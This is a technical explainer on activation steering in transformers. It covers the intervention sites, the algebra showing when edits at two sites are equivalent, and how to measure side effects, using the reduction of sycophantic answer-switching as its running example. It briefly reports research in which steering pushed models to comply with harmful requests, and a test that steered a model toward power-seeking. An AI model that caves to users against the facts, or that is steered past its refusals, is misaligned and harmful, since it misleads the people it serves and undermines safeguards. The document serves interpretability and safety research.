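# Choosing Where to Intervene in a Transformer to Control Its Behavior

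## The places in a transformer where behavior can be changed

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes a long series of vectors (lists of numbers) called activations, the last of which determines the probabilities of the next token. The model's weights, which are learned in training, determine how one activation turns into the next. Activation steering changes an activation while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed vector to it, and leaves the weights unchanged. The intervention site is the point in the computation where that change happens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have many possible intervention sites.

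A developer may want an assistant to stop giving in when a user wrongly objects to a correct answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether the T. rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, and the model correctly picks humans. When the user doubts this and asks if the model is sure, it apologizes and switches to the Stegosaurus. Genadi and colleagues ran this kind of challenge on Google's Gemma 3 4B with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The model kept a correct answer in 31% of cases and dropped one in 21%, so it gave up about two in five of its correct answers. In another 11%, the challenge led it to fix a mistake. A developer who only makes the model more stubborn would lose those corrections.

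Genadi and colleagues tried editing three kinds of activations inside a transformer layer: the residual stream, the output of the MLP and the outputs of attention heads. Edits are also possible at several other steps in the layer.

### One token through one layer

At the last token before the model's second answer, position $t$ in the conversation, a vector $x_t^l$ of $d$ numbers enters layer $l$. This vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made that name, and the way of seeing transformers that goes with it, standard. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that word or word piece, and each layer adds to it twice. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added.

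The layer first makes a normalized copy of the stream. (The superscript $l$ is left off everything but the stream from here on.)

$$z_t = \mathrm{Norm}(x_t^l)$$

In Meta's open-weight Llama models, this step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The length of $x_t^l$ therefore has almost no effect on what the attention heads receive, but the stream itself keeps the unnormalized vector.

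Each attention head $h$ multiplies $z_t$ by three matrices of its own to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t^h = W_Q^h z_t,\qquad k_t^h = W_K^h z_t,\qquad v_t^h = W_V^h z_t$$

The head compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$. A softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$A_{ts}^h = \frac{\exp\left(q_t^h\cdot k_s^h/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp\left(q_t^h\cdot k_r^h/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

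Here $d_h$ is the dimension of a query or key. To encode word order, Llama and many other models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before taking the dot product, a step the formula omits. Adding a fixed vector to a query before the rotation is therefore a different edit from adding it afterward.

The head output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$o_t^h = \sum_{s\le t} A_{ts}^h\, v_s^h$$

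If most of a head's weight falls on the words in which the user expressed doubt, then $o_t^h$ consists mostly of the values of those words. This is the only step in the layer where information passes from one token to another. Next comes the output projection, which maps each head output back to $d$ numbers, and the first addition:

$$a_t = \sum_h W_O^h\, o_t^h,\qquad x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x_t^l + a_t$$

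Textbooks usually describe attention as stacking the head outputs and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals the sum above, so each head makes a separate contribution to the stream, which is why it makes sense to edit a single head.

The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then works on each token separately. It normalizes the stream again, expands it to a much longer vector, and projects the result back down before the second addition:

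$$z'_t = \mathrm{Norm}(x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}}),\qquad n_t = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}} z'_t)\odot (W_{\mathrm{up}} z'_t)$$

$$m_t = W_{\mathrm{down}}\, n_t,\qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + m_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and SiLU is a smooth function that is near zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. The entries of $n_t$ are the activations of individual neurons, and $m_t$ is the MLP output. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

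### The candidate sites in a real model

Llama 3.1 8B is a convenient example because much steering research uses it, and anyone can download its weights and edit any activation. It is old for a model; Meta's model card gives its release date as July 23, 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists its configuration: 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, an MLP width of 14,336, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. Each head has a dimension of 128 (4,096 divided by 32).

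| Site | Symbol | Numbers per token | How many per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | $x_t^l$ | 4,096 | 1 |
| Normalized attention input | $z_t$ | 4,096 | 1 |
| Query | $q_t^h$ | 128 | 32 |
| Key | $k_t^h$ | 128 | 8 |
| Value | $v_t^h$ | 128 | 8 |
| Attention weights | $A_{ts}^h$ | one per visible token | 32 |
| Head output | $o_t^h$ | 128 | 32 |
| Attention output | $a_t$ | 4,096 | 1 |
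| Residual stream between attention and MLP | $x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}}$ | 4,096 | 1 |
| Neuron activations | $n_t$ | 14,336 | 1 |
| MLP output | $m_t$ | 4,096 | 1 |

The model's 32 layers have 1,024 head outputs and 458,752 neurons in total. The developer also has to choose whether to intervene on the tokens of the user's objection, the reply as the model writes it, or every token. An intervention site is therefore defined by its component, layer and token position, and two methods that both "steer the residual stream" may differ in layer and position.

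The sites differ in how much of the computation an edit changes at once. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) contrasts adding a vector to the residual stream, which changes the queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together, with adding one to a query, which affects that query's head only through the attention weights. Everything downstream can still change in response to the query edit, but a researcher can write down its first effect exactly, which is much harder for an edit to the residual stream.

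Papers don't always use these names the same way. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses "head output" for the vector after the output projection, which has 4,096 entries in this model. People who steer heads more often use it for the 128-entry vector before the projection, $o_t^h$, as the table does. "Layer 13" can mean the stream entering layer 13 or leaving it. Gemma 2 also applies extra normalization to the attention and MLP outputs (*DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025), so an edit to its MLP output can come before or after a rescaling. These details are easy to get wrong when reproducing a result.

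### Grouped-query attention

The table has 32 queries per layer but only 8 keys and 8 values, because having fewer keys and values makes text generation faster. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and the hardware must load that whole cache for every new token. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed dividing the query heads into groups, with one key and one value per group. One group per head gives ordinary multi-head attention, and a single group for the whole layer gives the older multi-query attention.

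Their tests used T5-XXL, a Google model that reads a text and writes another from it. With ordinary attention, it took 1.51 seconds per sample and averaged 47.2 on a set of summarization, translation and question-answering tasks. With eight groups, it took 0.28 seconds and averaged 47.1. With a single group, it took 0.24 seconds and averaged 46.6. Most modern large language models use the grouped form, according to *HydraHead* (2026). In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token, while separate keys and values for all 32 heads would require 262,144.

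The layer equations change only slightly. Head $h$ uses the key and value of its group $g(h)$, so $k_s^h$ becomes $k_s^{g(h)}$ and $v_s^h$ becomes $v_s^{g(h)}$. Heads 1 to 4 share one pair, heads 5 to 8 share the next, and so on. This matters more for steering because an edit to a shared vector affects every head in the group. If the developer has traced the giving-in to head 7, editing that head's query or output changes only head 7 at that step. Editing its value changes heads 5 to 8, and each passes the change on through its own output projection. Software can copy the shared value to each head and edit only one copy, but then the edited vector is no longer the one in the cache.

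Code written for older models can therefore go wrong on newer ones. *Weight Patching* (2026) intervenes on the weights of single heads. It could slice Llama 2 13B head by head because each head has its own keys and values, but it needed a separate procedure for Llama 3.1 8B. Descriptions of the grouping can also be wrong. Torop and colleagues plot how well each head's value separates texts with and without a behavior, and their plots for Llama 3.1 8B show blocks of four identical results, as expected. Their caption gives the model "4 groups", but the published configuration has eight groups of four heads.

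### The mean-difference vector

Having picked a site, the developer needs something to add there. The usual choice is the mean-difference vector. Collect texts in which the model gives in and texts in which it holds its ground, run the model on both sets, and record the activation at the chosen site. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation with the behavior and $\mu^-$ the average without it, then

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-,\qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

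where $x$ stands for the activation at whatever site the developer chose and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive $\alpha$ promotes the behavior and a negative one suppresses it. The vector has the same length as the activation, 4,096 entries for the stream of Llama 3.1 8B and 128 for one of its queries.

Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let the activations be $(3,1)$, $(5,2)$ and $(4,3)$ in three cases where the model gives in, and $(1,2)$, $(2,4)$ and $(0,3)$ in three where it does not. The averages are

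$$\mu^+ = (4,2),\qquad \mu^- = (1,3),\qquad v = (3,-1)$$

Now a new conversation produces the activation $(4,1)$. To tell which group it resembles, measure from the midpoint between the averages, $(2.5, 2.5)$, and take the dot product with $v$:

$$(1.5,\,-1.5)\cdot(3,\,-1) = 6$$

A positive score puts the activation on the giving-in side. Increasing $\alpha$ by 1 raises the score by $v\cdot v = 10$. A strength of $-0.5$ moves the activation to $(2.5, 1.5)$, where the score is $1$, still positive. The score reaches zero at $-0.6$, and at $-1$ the activation is $(1,2)$ with a score of $-4$.

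This method can push activations too far because it adds the same vector every time, whether or not the model was about to give in. With a strength of $-1$, an activation already at $(1,2)$ moves to $(-2,3)$, further out than any of the six examples. Real models behave unpredictably on activations unlike those they normally produce, and too much strength often makes their text incoherent. Crossing a midpoint in activation space also doesn't guarantee that the answer changes, because later layers may make little use of that direction.

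*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of finding a steering direction on LLaMA 7B, taking the difference between mean activations and training a classifier, with the strength tuned separately for each. Its score multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by declining to answer. The unsteered model scored 30.5%, a random direction 31.2%, the classifier's direction 34.8% and the mean difference 42.3%. The mean difference also shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary text more than the classifier's direction did (a divergence of 0.27 against 0.06), so some of its lead may come from tolerating stronger steering. There is also a proof of its optimality, which belongs with the discussion of the residual stream. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) still presents the mean difference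 as the standard method, with the layer chosen on held-out data.

### How steering began

Earlier methods for controlling text by altering activations required a separate classifier or a new optimization for each vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed only one pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference to the residual stream at the input of a chosen layer. They called this method activation addition. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice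 question but ended with different answer letters, so subtracting their activations canceled most of the question's effect. The team added the average difference to the residual stream at every position after the user's prompt, and found that this worked best at and near layer 13 in the 7B model.

Sycophancy was one of the seven behaviors studied. In one example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 7B generates a reply calling this a great idea when the vector is added, and a warning about sugar and fat when it is subtracted. On multiple-choice questions, subtracting the vector in the 13B model lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60.

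Inference-time intervention, introduced by Li and colleagues, shifts the head output $o_t^h$ after attention and before the output projection. It does this only in the few heads that best separate true answers from false ones (48 of the 1,024 in LLaMA 7B). They argued that editing a few heads leaves the irrelevant ones alone, unlike editing the whole residual stream. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, the method raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. They measured the strength of the shift in standard deviations of each head's activations along the chosen direction, so their value of 15 can't be compared directly with the multiplier of 2 in the dessert example.

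Both approaches are still in use. *IDEEA* (2026) collects its activations at the head outputs, following Li and colleagues, while *LocUS* (2026) starts from the difference of means in the residual stream and then confines the edit to a small set of heads. Panickssery and colleagues had suggested trying sites outside the stream, such as the MLP output before it is added to the stream, which they hoped would have more targeted effects. Torop and colleagues steered queries and values directly, inside the attention head.

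## When two intervention sites amount to the same change

Panickssery and colleagues hoped that steering the MLP output before it joins the residual stream would have more targeted effects than steering the stream. But adding the same vector at either site gives the same result, because the layer's next step is to add the MLP output to the stream, and the sum is the same whichever term includes the vector. Steering the MLP output therefore has a different effect only if the vector is different. It usually is, because the mean difference at the MLP output differs from the one in the stream.

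### Following a fixed vector through the layer

Let $c$ be a fixed vector as long as the stream and $u$ a fixed vector as long as one head's output, with the steering strength already multiplied in. Adding $c$ to the MLP output gives

$$x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + (m_t + c) = x_t^{l+1} + c$$

and adding it to the attention output gives

$$x_t^l + (a_t + c) = x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + c$$

where $x_t^{l+1}$ and $x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}}$ are the unsteered streams. Every later component receives the same input either way, so the next-token probabilities agree up to rounding error. This holds at each token separately. It does not make the stream before attention interchangeable with the stream after it, because a vector added before attention also changes what the heads compute.

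A head's output passes through one matrix on its way to the stream:

$$W_O^h(o_t^h + u) = W_O^h o_t^h + W_O^h u$$

Adding $u$ to the head output is the same as adding $W_O^h u$ to the stream just after attention. If a researcher edits several heads in a layer, the edits add up to a single vector in the stream. Inference-time intervention adds a fixed vector to each head it edits, because Li and colleagues computed in advance the standard deviations that scale it. Their edit to 48 heads therefore amounts to adding at most one fixed vector per layer to the stream.

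A change to the residual stream can't always be reproduced by editing a few attention heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, but one head can write only to a subspace of at most 128 dimensions, and three heads to one of at most 384. Editing only a few heads therefore limits which vectors a researcher can add, but those vectors can still affect every later layer, since each takes the whole stream as input.

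Values come one step earlier. If a researcher adds $u$ to every value the head reads, then

$$\sum_{s\le t} A_{ts}^h (v_s^h + u) = o_t^h + u\sum_{s\le t} A_{ts}^h = o_t^h + u$$

because the attention weights sum to one. Torop and colleagues prove this as part of a general result on steering inside a head. The rotation that encodes word order doesn't interfere, since it applies only to queries and keys. With grouped-query attention, the stream receives the sum of $W_O^h u$ over the heads that share the value.

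If the researcher edits only some tokens, a set $S$, the head output moves by less:

$$o_t^h + \Big(\sum_{s\in S} A_{ts}^h\Big)u$$

Take a head with two-dimensional values that writes to a three-dimensional stream. It gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three tokens, the first of which is "sure" in the user's "Are you sure?" Let the values be $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(4,4)$, and let

$$W_O = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad u=(1,-1)$$

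The unedited head output is

$$0.6\,(1,0)+0.3\,(0,2)+0.1\,(4,4)=(1,1)$$

Adding $u$ to all three values turns them into $(2,-1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(5,3)$, and the output becomes

$$0.6\,(2,-1)+0.3\,(1,1)+0.1\,(5,3)=(2,0)$$

which is $(1,1)+u$. The head's contribution to the stream goes from $(2,1,2)$ to $(4,0,2)$, a change of $(2,-1,0)$, which is $W_O u$. All three edits (to the values, to the head output and to the stream) give the same result.

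Editing only the value of "sure" changes the stream by $(1.2,-0.6,0)$, and editing only the third token's value changes it by $(0.2,-0.1,0)$. If the head gave "sure" a weight of 0.2 in another conversation, the same edit would have a third of the effect. An edit to selected values therefore changes the stream in a fixed direction, but the size of the change varies with where the head attends.

### A reasoning vector that could skip attention

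Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) found a case of this equivalence in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a study of how steering vectors improve mathematical reasoning. They froze the model's weights and added one vector to the stream at the output of one layer. They trained this vector by reinforcement learning, instead of obtaining it by averaging, to increase the share of math problems the model solved. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, averaged 14.3% accuracy across six math benchmarks without steering, 36.9% with a vector at the second-to-last layer and 43.8% after full fine-tuning.

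Only one layer comes after that vector, so the team could test which parts of that layer mattered. Adding the vector after the layer's attention block, so that no head received it, preserved more than half of the gain. Sending it into one particular value projection recovered the rest, whereas any single query or key projection had little effect. The vector's effect through attention therefore did not come from changing where the heads attended.

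A vector $s$ that takes the value path adds $W_O W_V s$ to the stream whatever the attention weights are. The useful part of the original edit should then be roughly equivalent to adding

$$s + W_O W_V s$$

just before the MLP. The derivation ignores the normalization in front of attention, which Sinii and colleagues call a strong assumption. They checked the conclusion by training a new vector directly at the point between attention and the MLP. It reached 38.8%, at least as good as the original. Moving the old vector past attention lost accuracy, but a vector fitted to the new place did not.

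The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less clear. The moved vector kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. A vector trained after attention still scored 19.9%, compared with 20.1% for the original. Attention may have contributed little, or many heads may have contributed together in a way that one fixed vector could imitate, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

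### Where the equivalence fails

The derivations hold only if the edit adds the same vector every time and every step between the two sites is linear. Queries and keys fail the second condition because they affect the head output only through the softmax. A fixed vector added to a query changes the attention weights by an amount that depends on the keys, so no fixed vector added to the residual stream can reproduce the effect.

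Normalization is also nonlinear. Adding $c$ to the stream before a normalization is a different edit from adding it to the normalized copy, and the difference depends on the activation's length. For example, adding a steering vector of length 10 turns a perpendicular activation of length 10 by 45 degrees, but turns one of length 100 by only about 6 degrees. Because normalization discards length, the edit changes the next block's input mainly through this turn. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, found that activations get longer through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a strength that works in one layer may be too weak or too strong in another.

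In one case, the normalization nearly canceled the steering. Vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained at layers 23 and 24 of the Qwen model reached about 21% accuracy, while those at layers 22 and 25 reached 35.5% and 38.2%. The team then trained vectors at each step between the layer 24 and layer 25 MLPs. Steering just after layer 25's input normalization recovered most of the lost accuracy, which shows that this normalization had limited the layer 24 vector.

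This doesn't affect the equivalence between the attention output and the stream after it in Llama, because both edits come before the same normalization. Gemma 2's extra normalization does break it:

$$x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = x_t^l + \mathrm{Norm}(a_t)$$

Normalization rescales a vector added to $a_t$ along with everything else the attention block produced. Because the normalized result has a roughly fixed length, a large edit shrinks the contributions of the unedited heads. Adding the vector after this normalization restores the equivalence, but this isn't possible for edits to head outputs and values, which always come before it. The same applies to Gemma 2's MLP output.

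#### Projections and rotations

Some methods don't add a fixed vector at all. Directional ablation removes whatever an activation $h$ contains along a unit vector $d$:

$$h \leftarrow h - d\,(d\cdot h)$$

Suppose the residual stream has a component of 5 along $d$ before attention, and attention adds 1. Projecting $d$ out of the attention output removes the 1 and leaves 5. Projecting $d$ out of the stream after attention removes all 6. A researcher editing only outputs would also have to project $d$ out of the embedding and the output of every earlier attention block and MLP to get the second result.

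Angular steering rotates the activation within a fixed plane. If $p$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the plane, and $w_\theta$ is the unit vector in the plane at the target angle $\theta$, then

$$h \leftarrow h - p + \lVert p\rVert\, w_\theta$$

The change, $\lVert p\rVert w_\theta - p$, differs for each activation. The length of $h$ stays the same, as *Selective Steering* (2026) also proves for its own rotations. Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalized copy before every attention block and MLP. A variant rotates only activations that already point toward the behavior.

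They also show that, when a normalization follows, addition and ablation can both be described as rotations whose angle depends on the activation. Ablation always leaves the activation at 90 degrees to the behavior's direction, while addition can turn it by any amount below 180 degrees. This fits their results on refusal, where they steered six models toward complying with harmful requests and counted harmful replies with the HarmBench classifier. Tuned addition and tuned rotation got identical scores on all six. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both produced harmful replies to 87.5% of requests, compared with 39.4% for ablation and 1.9% without steering.

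In that comparison, every method worked in the plane containing the activation and the refusal direction, so the plane changed with each activation. The choice of plane seems to have mattered more for the quality of the text. The perplexity of the same model's replies (how improbable they are under the unsteered model) rose as high as 33.5 at some angles in the changing plane but never exceeded 2.8 in the fixed plane.

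#### Edits that multiply the activation by a matrix

Trained methods often learn a matrix $B$ and add $Bh$ to the activation. At the MLP output, this adds $Bm_t$. In the stream leaving the layer, it adds $B(x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + m_t)$, which also depends on what attention and all the earlier layers have written. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how well the second edit can imitate the first. Put the MLP outputs for a set of examples in a matrix $X$, and the streams entering the MLP in a matrix $Y$. For a given edit $B$ at the MLP output, the smallest relative error that any matrix $A$ can achieve in the stream is

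$$\min_A \frac{\lVert A(X+Y) - BX\rVert^2}{\lVert BX\rVert^2} = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}\,\sin^2\theta_i$$

Here the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $BX$, which measure how strongly $BX$ varies along each of its main patterns. The angles $\theta_i$ measure how differently the two sites arrange the same examples. If the arrangements match, the angles are zero and the imitation is perfect.

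Adila and colleagues recommend editing the residual stream as it leaves the layer, partly because the MLP output had only 40–70% of the stream's magnitude in the small Llama model they measured, and an edit confined to the MLP output has no access to the rest. Their trained edits to the stream came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average across tasks, while training 0.04% as many parameters. Their argument about access holds for edits that multiply the activation by a matrix, but not for adding a fixed vector, which has the same effect at either site. If a method adds $Bh + c$, where $h$ is the activation at the site, only $c$ can be moved between the sites without changing its effect.

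### Comparing sites by comparing vectors

For constant additions, then, the choice between many sites in a layer comes down to which vector ends up in the stream. With mean-difference vectors, it's possible to see exactly how the choices differ. Write $\Delta$ for the mean difference at a site. The stream is a sum, so its mean difference is a sum too:

$$\Delta x^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = \Delta x^l + \Delta a,\qquad \Delta a = \sum_h W_O^h\,\Delta o^h$$

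A vector taken from the residual stream after attention includes everything earlier layers contributed to the difference. A vector taken from the attention output includes only what this layer's attention heads contributed. If the vector is taken from three heads, it includes only the contributions of those three.

This predicts that steering every head with its own mean difference should match steering the attention outputs at the same strength. Torop and colleagues happened to run almost exactly this test on Llama 3.1 8B, though they list the two as separate methods. On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, their tuning procedure selected all 1,024 heads at a strength of 1.0 for head steering, and all layers at a strength of 1.05 for attention-output steering. With either method, 73.7% of answers were truthful, 92.6% were informative and 67.1% were both. The methods also tied at 78.6% on the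 multiple-choice version, but the algebra doesn't explain that tie, because one edit used ten heads and the other used a single layer's whole attention output.

The same experiments show how much the choice of vector matters at a fixed place. In Llama, adding a constant to the attention output is the same operation as adding it to the stream after attention, and tuning on the open-ended questions selected all layers for both. The stream vector scored 74.9%, nearly eight points more than the attention-output vector. When the goal was to make the model more power-seeking, again with all layers steered, the attention-output vector did better, scoring 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.25 for the stream vector. The tuned strengths on TruthfulQA were 1.05 and 0.123, but these multiply vectors of different lengths, so they don't show which edit changed the stream more.

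Claims that one site is cleaner than another need the same scrutiny. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the incoherent text that steering can cause to the use of the residual stream, but when it steers three heads instead, it also adds a different vector. To test whether the site or the vector explains the difference, a researcher can compute $W_O^h u$ for each edited head, add up the results, and insert the total into the stream just after attention. In a model without Gemma's extra normalization, the output should match that of the head edit up to rounding error. If it doesn't, the code is probably steering somewhere other than intended. The length of the total also gives a common scale for comparing steering strength at the two sites.

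## Measuring control and side effects

It's safer to choose the measurements before comparing sites, because a developer who tries ten sites first will probably find some measure that favors one of them. For the assistant that gives in to objections, the main measurements are how often a challenge makes it drop a correct answer and how often a challenge leads it to correct a mistake. The developer also needs to know whether the change grows steadily with steering strength, whether the text stays coherent, whether the model keeps its skills and still follows instructions, and what happens to other behaviors.

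### Response to steering strength

If a vector controls a behavior, a larger dose should produce more of it, at least up to a point. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this with five evenly spaced strengths and four replies per strength to each of 96 prompts. A language model acting as judge scored every reply from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores, with slope

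$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_i (\alpha_i-\bar\alpha)\,s_i}{\sum_i (\alpha_i-\bar\alpha)^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of a reply at strength $\alpha_i$ and $\bar\alpha$ is the average strength. The average slope times the width of the range gives the total change in the behavior.

They kept to the range in which the text did not degenerate, since degenerate text can distort the measured effect of steering. For example, Izawa and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to be humorous, asked it about recycling, and steered it further toward humor. At strengths of 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the coherence scores were 78, 46, 11, 2 and 0.3, and by the end the reply consisted largely of the word "like". The humor scores were 88, 91, 87, 69 and 56 out of 100. A line through all five humor scores has a slope of about −13, but the decline reflects the loss of coherence, not a vector that steers away from humor.

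### Coherence and standard benchmarks

Izawa and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to assign both scores. On their coherence scale, 0 means that the text isn't valid English, 50 means that it rambles, and 100 means that it shows a clear understanding of the question, even if the answer is wrong. They averaged the scores across 200 replies per trait and five runs.

They then checked whether three more common measures would have detected the collapse. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, would have missed it. Scores fell by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the text had already disintegrated. This is probably because the team steered only the response, and a multiple-choice answer is too short for errors to build up.

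Perplexity also failed to predict the collapse in coherence. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding and subtracting the vector worsened perplexity by similar amounts, although coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when the vector was added. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity followed coherence more closely. Perplexity can miss repetition because the hundredth "like" in a row is easy to predict. The third measure, IFEval, tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Its scores declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower steering strengths.

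Standard benchmarks remain necessary because a model that can no longer do arithmetic could still write fluent, well-organized answers, and a judge that ignores correctness would rate them fully coherent.

### Effects on other behaviors

Ong and colleagues had a judge score each reply on 67 behaviors, so they could see which others changed when they steered one. In the three models they tested, steering one behavior significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

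The angle between two steering vectors is a poor predictor of these effects. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle is the same in both cases, so it can't predict opposite effects. Across the three models, cosine similarity and its variants explained at most 23% of the variation in effects. Similarity to the refusal direction also did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal. A developer who finds that the anti-sycophancy vector is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction therefore still has to test whether steering with it changes refusal.

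Testing everything takes a lot of computation, since the full set of measurements required about 128,000 replies per model. Ong and colleagues also trained a predictor on unsteered text alone. For the 10% of side effects it ranked as largest, it predicted the direction correctly 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Such predictions could help developers choose which behaviors to test first. Reply length is also easy to record, and it is useful because about 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, from terse to elaborate answers. But length alone explained at most 19% of the effects, so correcting for it would leave most of them in place.

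### Unequal vector lengths

The same steering multiplier can produce edits of different sizes at different sites, because mean-difference vectors taken at different sites differ in length. Suppose the stream vector has length 20, and the vectors for the three heads sum to a vector of length 4 after the output projection maps them into the stream. With a multiplier of 2, the stream edit has length 40 and the head edit has length 8. If the stream edit then changes the behavior more and damages the text more, the developer may only have compared a large edit with a small one. The heads would need a multiplier of 10 to match the length of the stream edit.

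Izawa and colleagues tried strengths of up to 10 in the residual stream and at the attention output, but up to 14 at selected heads, where the traits rose more gradually. They extended the range when a trait had not peaked within it.

Unequal vector lengths can also distort a comparison of methods at a single site. To compare methods fairly, Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, used the same layer and location for every vector and chose each multiplier, from 0.5 to 3, on validation questions. But the mean difference kept its natural length, a classifier's vector had the length of one standard deviation, and a principal component (the direction in which a set of activations varies most) had length 1, so it could be scaled to a length of at most 3. The mean difference performed best on all seven behaviors, with 90% accuracy on refusal questions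 compared with 64% for the principal component of the differences. Im and Li found that the principal component was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated the examples. That may well be the main reason it did worse, but a wider range of multipliers would have helped to rule out length.

Scaling every vector to the same length is an improvement. Ong and colleagues do this, then multiply each vector by a factor that adjusts for differences between layers. But vectors of equal length can still have very unequal effects, because some directions affect later layers much more than others do.

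A developer can compare sites by sweeping the intervention strength at each one, from no visible effect to incoherent text, and plotting the behavior against coherence with one point per strength. The plot shows which site produces more of the behavior at the same coherence. The units of strength don't affect this comparison, as long as each sweep covers the useful range in small enough steps.

### The coherence trade-off score

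Curves from different sites often cross, so it helps to have a single number as well. Izawa and colleagues average the best trait level that a site can reach while coherence stays above a floor. Let $P$ be the set of points for one site, each with a trait score $t$ and a coherence score $c$. The best trait level available at coherence $c$ or better is

$$t_P(c)=\max\{t' : (t',c')\in P,\ c'\ge c\}$$

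and the score is its average between the floor $\tau$ and an upper limit $c_{\max}$:

$$\mathrm{Score}_\tau(P)=\frac{1}{c_{\max}-\tau}\int_\tau^{c_{\max}} t_P(c)\,dc$$

The upper limit is the highest coherence that all the sites in the comparison can reach, which is the lowest of their maximum coherence values.

Suppose that three strengths at one site give a trait level of 30 with coherence 95, 60 with coherence 88, and 90 with coherence 70. Let the floor be 80 and the common maximum 90. If the developer requires a coherence between 80 and 88, the best available trait level is 60. Between 88 and 90, only the weakest setting qualifies, and the level is 30. The score is

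$$\frac{8\times 60 + 2\times 30}{10} = 54$$

The strongest setting contributes nothing because its coherence is below the floor. For suppressing a trait, the same calculation uses 100 minus the trait score.

With a floor of 80, three selected heads scored higher than the residual stream in most of the team's tests. But the score depends on several choices. Testing more strengths can raise the score but not lower it. If the developer adds a strength that gives a trait level of 70 with coherence 84, the score rises from 54 to 58, even though the site is the same. Izawa and colleagues listed 13 strengths for the heads and 11 for the stream, which may have given the heads a small advantage.

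A site's score also depends on the other sites in the comparison. If one of them never gets above a coherence of 85, the common maximum drops to 85 and the score in the example becomes 60, so scores from separate comparisons aren't comparable. The score also depends on the floor, which is a judgment about how much damage is acceptable. With a floor of 60, the strongest setting qualifies and the example scores 68. It therefore makes sense to report the score at several floors and to show the curves.

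### Controls

Any large enough edit will change what a model writes, so the basic control is a random vector of the same length at the same site. In Ong and colleagues' tests, random vectors moved the judged scores by only about 0.007 points, far less than the typical side effect of a real vector. A stricter control shuffles the labels on the examples and recomputes the mean difference. The resulting vector reflects how activations normally vary but has no systematic link to the behavior. Because the shuffled groups have nearly equal means, this vector is short, and the developer has to scale it up to the length of the real one.

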